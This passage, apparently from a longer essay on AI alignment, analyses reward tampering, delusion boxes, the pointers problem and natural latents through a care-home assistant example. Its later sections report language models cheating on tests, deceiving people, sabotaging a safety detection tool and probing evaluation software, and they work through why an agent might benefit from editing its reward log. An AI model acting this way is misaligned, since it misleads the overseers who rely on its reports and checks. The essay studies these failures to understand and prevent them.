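and takes the action with the highest result. Here *a* is the action, *h* is the history of everything the agent has received and done, and *z* is a possible state of the latent variables. P(*z* | *h*, *a*) is the probability that the model gives to *z* if the agent takes *a* after *h*. *U*(*z*) is the value the agent places on *z*, and the sum runs over every possible *z*. Observations affect the choice through *h*, but *U* doesn't take them as an input.

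In the care home with the button, a resident presses "yes", and the model gives a probability of 0.9 that she is well. The assistant can leave her alone or send a nurse, who would fix whatever is wrong. Utility is 1 if the resident is well and 0 if she is unwell, minus 0.05 for the nurse's time if one is sent. Leaving her alone has an expected utility of 0.9, and sending the nurse has 0.95. The assistant therefore sends the nurse even though the resident pressed "yes", and it may never find out whether she needed one.

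The assistant couldn't have learned the figure of 0.9 from button presses alone, so that figure must have come from the designers or from other evidence. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies an easier case, in which an agent never perceives its reward but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, which may take a lot of resources. In the care home, the experiment might be a full medical examination.

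### The delusion box

An agent that values its reward input can sometimes get more reward by changing the input than by changing the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. They gave the box to four agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in but could not run on any real computer.

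Suppose a bug lets the care assistant replace every log entry it receives with a 1. It can spend the day helping residents, or ignore them and use the bug.

| | Residents who are well | Inputs that read 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps residents | 70% | 66% |
| Uses the bug | 50% | 100% |

An assistant that values its input uses the bug, because 100% is higher than 66%. An assistant that values welfare as a latent variable helps the residents, because 70% is higher than 50%. Its model predicts that using the bug will make every input read 1, but that the inputs will then carry no information about anybody's welfare.

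The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let *p* be its probability that it does, and *r* the average reward it would get in that case without using it. Trying the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward in every world that has no box. So Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent uses the box, at the latest, when

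*p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.66, this happens once the agent is 75% sure.

Replacing the reward with a goal didn't help, because Ring and Orseau defined the goal-seeking agent's success by its observations, which it could fake with the box. Their prediction-seeking agent used the box to make its inputs predictable. Only the agent that sought knowledge of its environment didn't use the box constantly, because doing so would have stopped it from learning more.

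They also considered an environment that can alter an agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can get full reward forever, as long as nothing changes its code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive.

### Evaluating plans inside the model

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed that an agent should use its current utility function to score the outcomes it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the idea with an agent that has a built-in box for issuing rewards. If the agent aims for a high output from the box, breaking into the box is a good plan. But if the agent runs the predicted results of each plan through the box before acting, the plan of breaking in gets a low score.

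Dewey's utility function takes the agent's whole history as input, including its actions, so it can penalize any history in which the agent rewrote its own observations. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that such a function can always prevent this tampering if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward only that policy. However, designers who could write down that policy would have little need for the utility function.

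Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the states of the model. He compares this to caring about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and what he cares about is how they are and not what he currently observes. If *q* is the most probable model given the history *h*, the utility of that history is

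*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*(*h*, *z*),

where *z* is now a history of the model's internal states.

Hibbard tested the idea in an environment with three on–off variables. The agent sees two of them, unless it chooses to overwrite its view of both. Its utility is 1 whenever its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed". The visible pair usually repeats a seven-step cycle, which generally continues from the right place after the agent has overwritten its view for a while. Two on–off variables have only four joint states, too few to represent seven steps, so the agent infers a third. At each step, there is a 1% chance that one of the variables takes an unexpected value. If the agent overwrote its view, it would miss these surprises and guess less accurately, so it leaves its view alone.

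At each step, the hidden variable in this example equals the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier. Hibbard's proof therefore concerns a target that is latent but can be inferred from the data. The result also depends on the environment being unpredictable. In a predictable environment, an agent that had learned the model would lose nothing by overwriting its view.

Hibbard acknowledges that his agent's specification must match something in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. That model might contain no matching unobserved variable, or several. For the care assistant, "the residents are well" might match welfare, physical health or a habit of saying yes, and we would need a theory of reference to determine which match is correct. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has since defined optimal policies for a general class of utility functions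 that includes Hibbard's, but this doesn't determine what the variables in those functions refer to.

Everitt and colleagues generalise Hibbard's proposal to *belief-based rewards*, which depend on the agent's summary of what it has learned. In their example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area on a grid, but it can visit a certain square to make a fake diamond appear in its own observations. The agent's first observations are genuine, and it can later remove the fakes. A model can therefore predict future observations better by tracking the real diamonds, and designers can base rewards on the agent's beliefs about them.

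This requires that some possible observation would reveal whether the agent has done the task. In the home with the button, no observation would, so learning to predict the signals does not push the model to represent welfare separately from reports. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and further training may change how the model encodes them. An agent that considers how its later versions will plan might then try to prevent changes to its model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no such incentive if it plans as though its current model will stay in use.

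None of these designs stops an agent from changing the people whose values it serves. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except more of the drug. An agent that correctly locates value in people might give them the drug, because their new desires would be easy to satisfy.

### The pointers problem

These designs attach a goal to a variable in the agent's own model, but the concept of welfare that matters is in the designers' model. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth asks what, if anything, in the world or in someone else's model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. He thinks this question is the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

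Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone values by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. Occasionally the pictures include a news broadcast about mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person mainly wants to keep genocide out of the news.

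The person ranks worlds by their *estimate* of how good each one is, but they care about the actual state of the world. Asking them to rank the AI's possible actions instead wouldn't solve this, because people can't foresee all the consequences of an action. Some actions might not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

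Observing the person more wouldn't be enough either. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. They may also care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, so those choices can't reveal how much they care. Wentworth stresses that people often care about hidden differences between things that look the same from outside, such as a happy smile and a forced one.

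So far this suggests that an AI should promote what people value and not their estimates of it. But someone might value the happiness of ghosts, and not just the belief that ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, no fact about the world corresponds to that variable in the person's model. An AI that plans with the person's model may then get the world wrong, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

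### Whether values can "actually be satisfied"

Wentworth concludes that talk of values "actually being satisfied" is a *type error*, the programming term for giving an operation the wrong kind of input, such as trying to divide a word by a number. Values take states of a person's model as input, but the world is not such a state.

This conclusion is too strong. Let *g* be a rule that takes the state of the world, *x*, and returns the corresponding values of the person's latent variables. The world then satisfies the person's values to the degree

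*U*(*g*(*x*)),

which has no type error in it. Wentworth himself thinks that such a rule exists for some concepts. Trees, for example, form a repeating pattern that even an alien could recognise, since examining one tree tells you about others. A real type error would affect trees just as much as ghosts.

If there are no ghosts, a wish about them has no referent, and whether it is satisfied depends on exactly what the person wants. The wish that no ghost should suffer is satisfied, but the wish that a grandmother's ghost should be happy is unsatisfied, or perhaps neither satisfied nor unsatisfied. Wentworth's genocide example also needs a rule like *g*, because we can't say that the person's estimate was wrong unless there was something for it to be wrong about, as he points out himself.

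His argument does show that nobody has a general method for finding *g*. Theories that base content on causes, training history or shared language are, in effect, proposals for such a method. They agree about trees in easy cases, but disagree about welfare when the system receives only reports.

### Demski's depression example

Demski agrees that ontology is a large part of the problem, but thinks the ghost example can mislead. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts can often keep the rest of their values. It is harder for someone whose ideas about honesty and family duty all rest on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. Learning the truth would change their mind somehow, but they wouldn't trust their first reaction and would want time to think.

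His main example is depression. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and withdrawal from friends. Many psychologists think there is no such single cause and that these problems reinforce each other. Suppose people can't grasp this more detailed model but still want to get rid of depression, and an AI uses the detailed model, which has no variable for depression. The AI could do harm by convincing people that depression had gone, or do a poor job by adopting their simpler model.

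Statisticians have had a similar argument about latent variables. Brian Everitt wrote in 1984 that latent variables "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables" (quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, 2010). On his view, "verbal ability" is shorthand for the correlations between certain tests, though it may still be a useful concept. If depression is like this, an AI can relieve it by changing the pattern of linked problems, and it doesn't need a further variable. The view is much less plausible for pain, because a resident who hides his pain perfectly is still in pain, whatever the home's records contain.

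Wentworth treats the problem as one of translation between two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that using the best of several bad ones could be dangerous. He suggests that the AI's estimates should track the truth *by the person's own standards* rather than match the person's estimates, since the AI could achieve a match by fooling people. For example, someone can have a concept of depression and still believe an outstanding psychiatrist judges it better than they do.

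In the case of the volunteer visits, families who didn't know about the coaching would estimate that 81% of residents were well, while the assistant, which knew about it, estimated 50%. An AI that had to match the families' estimates would say 81%, but by Demski's standard an AI should say 50%, because the families would agree that knowing about the coaching makes an estimate better.

This is an improvement, but the standard can be read in two ways, and both cause problems. If people only have to believe that the AI tracks the truth, the AI could meet the standard by persuading them, which brings back the problem of fooling people. If the AI really has to track the truth, there must be a truth about the variable, and we need *g* again. The most promising version may be to use what people counted as good evidence before the AI could influence them. The families' objection to coaching would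 then still count, even if a persuasive assistant later talked them out of it.

Even this version can't settle every case. The person whose morality depends on ghosts has no settled standard for what to value if ghosts don't exist. And if two AIs disagree about something unobservable, people's standards of evidence may not favour either view.

### Two models with the same predictions

A latent variable is *identifiable* if enough data would single out one answer about it. Often no amount of data would. Suppose each resident answers the usual question twice a day, and imagine two models of the answers:

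- In the welfare model, half the residents are well. Well residents say yes with probability 0.9 each time, unwell ones with probability 0.1, and once we know whether a resident is well, the two answers are independent.
- In the morning model, the latent variable is just the morning answer. Half the residents say yes in the morning, and each resident repeats the same answer in the evening with probability 0.82.

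In the welfare model, the probability of two yeses is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. In the morning model, it is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The models also give the same probabilities for the other combinations of answers, so no record of answers could distinguish them. But if an unwell resident politely says yes in the morning, the latent variable is "off" in the welfare model and "on" in the morning model. So a goal to turn the latent variable on would succeed under different conditions in the two models.

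Rewards raise the same difficulty. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to investigate which explanation of its reward is right.

Researchers in *causal representation learning* study when an algorithm can recover the hidden variables behind its data. For example, suppose two independent hidden quantities both follow bell curves with the same spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so an algorithm can't tell from the data which axes are the real ones. It can find the axes if the data are a linear mixture of independent hidden quantities and at most one of them follows a bell curve. When the data can depend on the hidden quantities in more complicated ways, researchers need additional assumptions or data.

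In some linear settings, researchers can recover all the hidden variables if, for each one, they have a dataset from an intervention that changed only that variable. They can instead try to recover only certain concepts, treating them as directions in the space of hidden variables. Under suitable conditions, *n* + 2 datasets that vary in the right ways are enough to recover *n* concepts.

In the care home, the staff could relieve some residents' pain, which would change their welfare but perhaps not their politeness. They could also make the answers anonymous, which would change how residents answer without changing their welfare. Such experiments might separate welfare from politeness in the model. But if residents whose pain had eased also said yes out of gratitude, the experiment would have changed two variables at once. Even if the experiments separated the variables perfectly, they wouldn't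 label them, so someone would still have to work out which one is welfare. Extracting the model's information about that variable would be a further task.

### Natural latents and shared concepts

Another approach asks which latent variables different agents could translate between, whatever models they had learned. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two groups of observations. They call a latent variable *natural* if it meets two conditions:

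- **Mediation:** once we know the latent variable, neither group tells us anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either group alone is enough to work out the latent variable.

The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. You can estimate it from any reasonably large region of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one region gives you almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

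Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable the other agent could use to explain the link between the two groups. They also prove the converse, that an agent has no such guarantee if its variable isn't natural. The other agent might use the first group of observations as its latent variable, as the morning model does. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

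Welfare satisfies mediation in the welfare model but not redundancy, because a single answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Suppose instead that a resident's welfare stays the same over 18 answers and that the polite lies are independent. If we split the answers into two groups of nine, the majority within a group is wrong less than once in 1,000 times, so either group leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about welfare. This makes welfare very nearly natural. Any latent variable that explains the link between the groups must determine welfare almost completely, so the first morning's answer alone cannot be such a variable.

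But the same people may be polite every day. An unwell person who always says yes gives the same answers in both groups as a contented person. The natural latent over the answers is then the habit of saying yes, which is much closer to the proxy than to the target. For welfare to be a natural latent, the assistant would need other observations from which it could also infer welfare, such as medical examinations.

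According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the world contains many patterns that almost any capable learner would learn to represent. Wentworth's version, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that most human concepts summarise information that is relevant far away, and that many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what a word could refer to before they hear it.

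Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* leads to a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory using an information desk. Clerks keep facts in notebooks labelled with the questions they help to answer, and must fetch every relevant notebook when a visitor asks several questions at once. To keep the pile small, they should use a separate notebook for facts that several answers share. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient ways of organising the same answers use nearly equivalent latent variables. But those variables depend on the questions, so if the assistant only ever had to answer questions about reports, it might never need a notebook on welfare.

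The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Huh and colleagues (2024) based their *Platonic representation hypothesis* on the convergence that some researchers have reported between larger models. You can test for this convergence by giving two networks the same pictures and checking whether each picture has the same nearest neighbours in both, or whether the distances between all the pictures match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that network size had inflated earlier scores. After they corrected for this, the agreement on nearest neighbours remained, but there was little evidence that the distances between all the pictures were converging.

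Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that Gröger and colleagues' correction of the scores could itself have removed the wider agreement, so the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the pattern of relations between items from the exact distances, and argues that the relations are what converge. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) models networks as machines that turn inputs into outputs through internal states, and reports a theoretical result that favours shared structure.

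Landau and Keren suggest that a stronger version of the natural abstraction hypothesis would need to look at how systems use their representations in tasks. This matters for goals too, because if the hypothesis is true, a capable assistant will probably have a concept of welfare but probably also a concept of reports, and its goal could use either.

### Lewis on eligible referents

In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis gave a different role to natural patterns. Putnam had argued that we can always reassign the referents of a theory's words so that its sentences stay true. Something besides the truth of what people say must therefore settle what they refer to. Lewis answered that some things are more *eligible* to be referents than others, because they correspond to real similarities in the world. For example, "green" refers to green rather than to "green if examined before 2050, and otherwise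 blue", because green is a much more natural property, even though everything people have said about green things might fit both. For Lewis, the best interpretation balances eligibility against fit with how people use the word.

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts which concepts learners will form, and experiments could count against it. Lewis's view is about what makes a concept refer to one thing rather than another. Either could be true even if the other were false. But if learners tend to represent natural patterns, and natural patterns are the most eligible referents, then misunderstandings between people and AI systems should be rarer than Putnam's argument suggests.

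Eligibility helps with the disjunction problem. "Well, or unwell but polite" is a less natural condition than "well", so S is less likely to be about it if both fit equally well. The distality problem is harder, because a report is also a natural thing for S to be about. Lewis measured a property's naturalness partly by how simply one could define it in terms of fundamental physics. By that measure, a 1 in a log may be more eligible than welfare, since a physical definition of welfare would be very long.

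Natural latents suggest another measure of eligibility, based on how many separate parts of a system reveal a variable. Temperature scores well because many separate parts of a gas reveal it. If eligibility works this way, welfare becomes more eligible as it affects more parts of a resident's life. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about translation between agents, so using them to measure eligibility requires a further argument about reference. The measure would also favour reports over welfare in a home where nearly all the assistant's observations depended on what residents were willing to say.

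## Rewards that fit two goals, and behavioural tests that separate them

A capable assistant may have separate concepts of welfare and reports, and its rewards may fit a goal about either. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would face this ambiguity itself. When people send an agent a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent has to work out what they liked. It may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute that conclusion.

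### Two models of one reward

Cohen explained the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box removes the problem of measuring what people want, which makes a different problem easier to see. The designers point a camera at the box, and software reads the number in the picture and passes it to the agent as a reward. On the *distal model*, the reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal model*, it equals the number the camera sees. The two models fit the past equally well if nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

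Cohen took these names from the distality problem, which concerns which link in a causal chain a state is about. His agent instead tries to infer which link its reward depends on.

For the care assistant, the distal model is that the reward is 1 when a resident is well. The proximal model is that the reward is 1 when the log entry is 1. Suppose for now that residents are always candid, so the two conditions never come apart. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new data on the odds between the models:

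Pr(proximal | data) / Pr(distal | data) = [Pr(proximal) / Pr(distal)] × [Pr(data | proximal) / Pr(data | distal)].

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If good care leaves a resident well with probability 0.9, both models give a probability of 0.9 to a reward of 1, so the ratio is 1. The same is true of a reward of 0. An assistant that starts with a credence of 0.1 in the proximal model has odds of 1 to 9, and after 1,000 evenings the odds are

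1/9 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1/9.

More data of this kind would never change them.

Polite lies would shift the odds the wrong way, toward the proximal model. Suppose the distal model allows for a random recording error on one evening in ten. The assistant reads in the medical notes that a resident is ill, but she says yes and the reward is 1. That reward had a probability of 0.1 under the distal model and 1 under the proximal model. The odds in favour of the proximal model therefore rise tenfold, from 1:9 to 10:9, and the assistant's credence in it rises from 10% to 53% after a single evening.

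### The value of a test

If residents are candid, the assistant could still learn more by editing the log. Suppose 1,000 evenings remain and honest work earns 0.9 per evening on average. An evening of editing earns 1 if the proximal model is right. If the distal model is right it earns 0, because the assistant has neglected the residents. With a credence of 0.1 in the proximal model, the expected cost of trying this once is

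0.9 − (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.8.

If the edit works, the assistant can repeat it on the other 999 evenings and earn 0.1 more each time than it would by honest work. If the edit fails, it goes back to honest work. The expected gain is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 999 = 9.99.

So the assistant gives up 0.8 for a gain of about 10. With 1,000 evenings left, the test is worth running if the assistant's credence in the proximal model is above about 0.9%. With a credence of 10%, it is worth running if more than 81 evenings remain. An agent that cared only about the current evening would never run it. Cohen and colleagues discuss such *myopia* as one of the remedies, though they have concerns about it.

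In the interview, Cohen set out the assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so takes account of the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the models is cheap compared with what the agent might gain.
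5. Some way of gaining lasting control over the reward is possible.

Cohen defends the first assumption with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points in each game, check its guesses, and use what it learns. The third assumption fails for an agent that plays only chess. "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than the proximal model, which includes a planet, a computer and a program that evaluates games, so the agent would spend no time on the proximal model. An agent that works in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

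The fourth assumption is more fragile than it looks in the calculation. If there is more than about a 1% chance that the staff notice the edit and switch the assistant off for good, the assistant does better by working honestly, because it has about 900 units of future reward to lose. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that risks little reward. That seems plausible in general, but less so where people check the records.

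An agent can also be designed to violate the second assumption. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. In the care home, honest work earns 900 under either model. Testing first earns 1,000 under the proximal model but 899.1 under the distal one. The pessimistic agent therefore compares 900 with 899.1 and leaves the log alone. This protects the residents only if the agent still considers the distal model sufficiently plausible.

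### What the test can refute

If the edited log produces a reward of 1 while the residents are unwell, the distal model has made a false prediction. The designers could make the proximal model's prediction false too, by sending rewards from a second copy of the log so that editing the first has no effect. But the assistant would then learn that its reward depends on the second copy, which is still a fact about the channel and not about welfare. The assistant always receives what the last link in the channel delivers, so a test that it scores by the reward it receives will always favour some proximal model.

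But another distal model survives the test. In this model, residents' wellbeing is what matters, and log entries are messages about it that somebody can falsify. Like the proximal model, it predicts that an edited log will show a 1, so the likelihood ratio is again 1, even after tampering. The two models predict the same inputs and differ only in what an input of 1 is worth. This fits the paper's statement that its agent can never tell the message from the referent, but it also means that no observation favours the message over the referent.

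So the argument applies only to an agent that already aims to maximise the reward it receives, and uses its models only to predict what will produce that reward. For such an agent, "Is my reward about welfare?" means "Will welfare get me reward?", and it can answer that by tampering. Tampering would not answer the question for an agent whose utility depends on an inferred variable, because that agent would regard the edited entry as false and refuse the edit, as it would refuse a delusion box.

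Designers might try to teach an agent the difference by giving it examples of falsified rewards. Cohen considers a button that tells the agent to ignore the current reward. The designers could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera, press the button, and hope that the agent learns not to value the number on the paper. The proximal model can fit these examples with a small change, so that the reward equals the number the camera sees except when someone presses the button.

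Cohen does see some promise in adding many such exceptions, since they complicate the proximal model and leave the distal one unchanged. Suppose the agent halves a model's initial probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Ten extra bits would then lower the proximal model's initial odds from 1:9 to 1:9,216. The test would no longer be worthwhile with 1,000 evenings left, but it would still be worthwhile with about 83,000. The remedy would therefore have to be stronger for agents that plan further ahead.

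### Whether reward becomes the aim

Turner challenges the idea that training produces an agent of the first kind. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing it without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza for the reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly.

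A note added in 2023 limits Turner's argument to model-free policy-gradient training. In this kind of training, the algorithm doesn't learn a model of how the environment works. An action that the network never takes can't earn a reward, so the algorithm has no occasion to strengthen it. Imagine that an untrained assistant edits the log on one evening in a million, at random, and that training lasts for 365,000 evenings. The chance that it ever edits the log is

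1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.31.

In more than two-thirds of such training runs, the assistant would never have tried to tamper. Its habits of arranging walks and calling nurses would have grown stronger, and it might have no tendency to do anything else for reward. (Training could still strengthen some broader tendency, such as making numbers go up, that later led it to the log.)

*Two Notions of a Goal* similarly distinguishes learning which states to pursue from choosing actions that bring them about. People do both at once, but an agent whose training has ended does only the second, so it does not necessarily pursue the reward that shaped what it pursues.

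Cohen accepts that a system can do a narrow task well without reasoning about what it should accomplish. He doubts that this works for an agent with broad responsibilities, because it will often face situations where its training doesn't settle what counts as success. An agent certain of one account of its goal would perform poorly in those situations, so he expects advanced agents to keep several. Even a blind search through possible policies would favour those that reason about their goal while acting. Cohen also grants that the distal model is a valid interpretation of the agent's past rewards, and that an agent fully convinced of it would not tamper.

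His reply makes it likely that a capable agent would be uncertain about its goal, but an agent can have that uncertainty without considering the log entry as a possible goal. A new nurse may wonder whether her manager cares more about residents' comfort or their independence, and try to find out, without ever thinking that a falsified chart would count as success at either. For uncertainty to lead to tampering, the agent must also include the reward channel among its possible goals and use the reward it receives to decide between them.

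There is reason to expect that the channel will at least be available as a goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that training gives systems an incentive to develop *situational awareness*, the ability to use knowledge about themselves and their circumstances when choosing actions. A system trained to follow requests does better if it knows what its supervisors are looking for. The same knowledge lets it reason about flaws in the feedback mechanism and exploit them only where it predicts nobody will notice. Once a system represents how people will grade its work, a goal tied to the grading fits the training data at least as well as the intended goal, and better wherever the graders make mistakes.

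Turner's condition that the agent never tries tampering also seems less likely to hold for recent language models. Developers train many of them on tasks with automatic checks, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. These models have many chances to discover that they can pass a check without doing the task, and training then strengthens whatever led them to pass it that way.

### Moving the coin

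Experimenters can sometimes find out which goal a system has acquired by separating things that always went together in training. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin that earned the reward always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles.

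Ngo and colleagues describe another experiment from the same study, in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so every key was useful, and an agent with the goal of collecting keys would have behaved much like one with the goal of opening boxes. When keys outnumbered boxes in the test, the agent kept collecting keys, even though most of them were no longer useful.

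These are cases of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. If the agent had bumped into walls after the coin moved, the test would only have shown that it couldn't cope with the change, a failure Ngo and colleagues call *capability misgeneralisation*. A change that reduces one of these failures can worsen the other. For example, some systems plan with one learned model that predicts the consequences of actions and another that predicts reward. Improving the consequence model usually makes the system more capable, but if the reward model is wrong, it also makes the system better at reaching the wrong outcome. In the care home, a better model of how residents respond to pressure would help an assistant whose goal is about reports to coach the residents.

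Neither game tested Cohen's distinction between a task and its score. The experiments only separated some objects in the games, such as the coin, wall, key and box, from others. An agent whose goal was the coin would have gone to the coin, and so would an agent whose goal was whatever number the game sent after it got the coin. To separate a task from its score, experimenters have to give the system a way to get the score without doing the task.

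### Reward hacking in language models

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is assigned. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) describes an experiment that separated the right answer from the rewarded one. Some prompts contained a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A, and the training rewarded A even when it was wrong. Models learned to give the answer in the cue, and their written reasoning usually defended it without mentioning the cue. The researchers had first taught some models to admit when a cue influenced them. These models also learned to follow the cues, but they almost always said so.

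This resembles fine-tuning on raters' mistaken beliefs. A model that aimed only at true answers would have ignored the professor once it could tell the answer was wrong. But the result fits both a goal of giving rewarded answers and a simple rule of agreeing with any expert in the prompt.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people about its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training with human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming tasks.

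The researchers then changed the instructions that the model saw during training. The model later showed much less deception and sabotage if the instructions had described reward hacking as allowed, and more if they had strictly warned against it. Rewarding the same kind of cheating therefore had different effects, depending on what the cheating meant in context.

That is difficult to explain if the model had learned only to manipulate programming tests, since sabotaging a safety tool is a different activity, or if it had learned to maximise reward, since nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. Anthropic's theory is that a model which learns to do one forbidden thing generalises to others. If so, neither the target (the task) nor the proxy (the reward) is a good description of what the model learned.

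Models also cheat when nobody has tried to teach them to. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or breaks its rules. In July 2026 the institute reported tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs for each model. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the software that ran the test. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and the institute attributes the differences between models mainly to how developers trained and aligned them. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because it used an automated monitor to find cheating, which may have missed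 some.

Two later benchmarks compare models from many companies. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives its cheating rates as 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists these rates:

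| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models have clearly improved, but even a low rate of cheating makes it likely that an agent will cheat at least once over many opportunities. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%. At 4.1%, the chance is more than 98%.

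### Goals or habits

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn reward hacking in training, when getting past a check earns the reward even if the task isn't done. Gray Swan calls this a "habit" and considers it a potentially large source of misalignment. A system with a habit differs from one with a goal because it responds to a type of situation regardless of the result, instead of choosing actions by predicting their results.

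The overall rate of cheating can't distinguish a coding model that edits the tests its program has to pass out of habit from one that edits them because it predicts a higher score. If each model faces 100 tasks and can edit the test file in 50, both cheat 50% of the time. Their behaviour differs when the experimenters tell them that a hidden copy of the tests will decide the score. The first model still edits the file in 50 tasks, but the second stops, or looks for the hidden copy.

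Some of the evidence looks more like the pursuit of a goal. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible. According to Help Net Security, the model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. A fixed response to a familiar situation is unlikely to have produced this behaviour. But the model might have been trying to solve the task, get a high score or finish what the user had asked for.

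Other evidence suggests that models cheat out of habit or because they misunderstand what people want. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the cheating. A system that cared about the score above everything else would have little reason to obey, unless it took the instruction as a sign that someone was checking. Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 11% on one benchmark and 4.1% on the other, so neither number measures how much the model "wants" a high score.

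Turner's definition suggests a stricter experiment than giving a model an impossible task and seeing whether it cheats. Honest work on such a task would produce neither a solution nor a score, so cheating doesn't show that the model prefers a score to a solution. To show that it is a reward optimizer, experimenters would have to let it choose between completing a task for a score of zero and scoring without completing the task. If it reliably chose the score across many kinds of task, and changed its methods when the route to the score changed, a goal about scores would be the better explanation.

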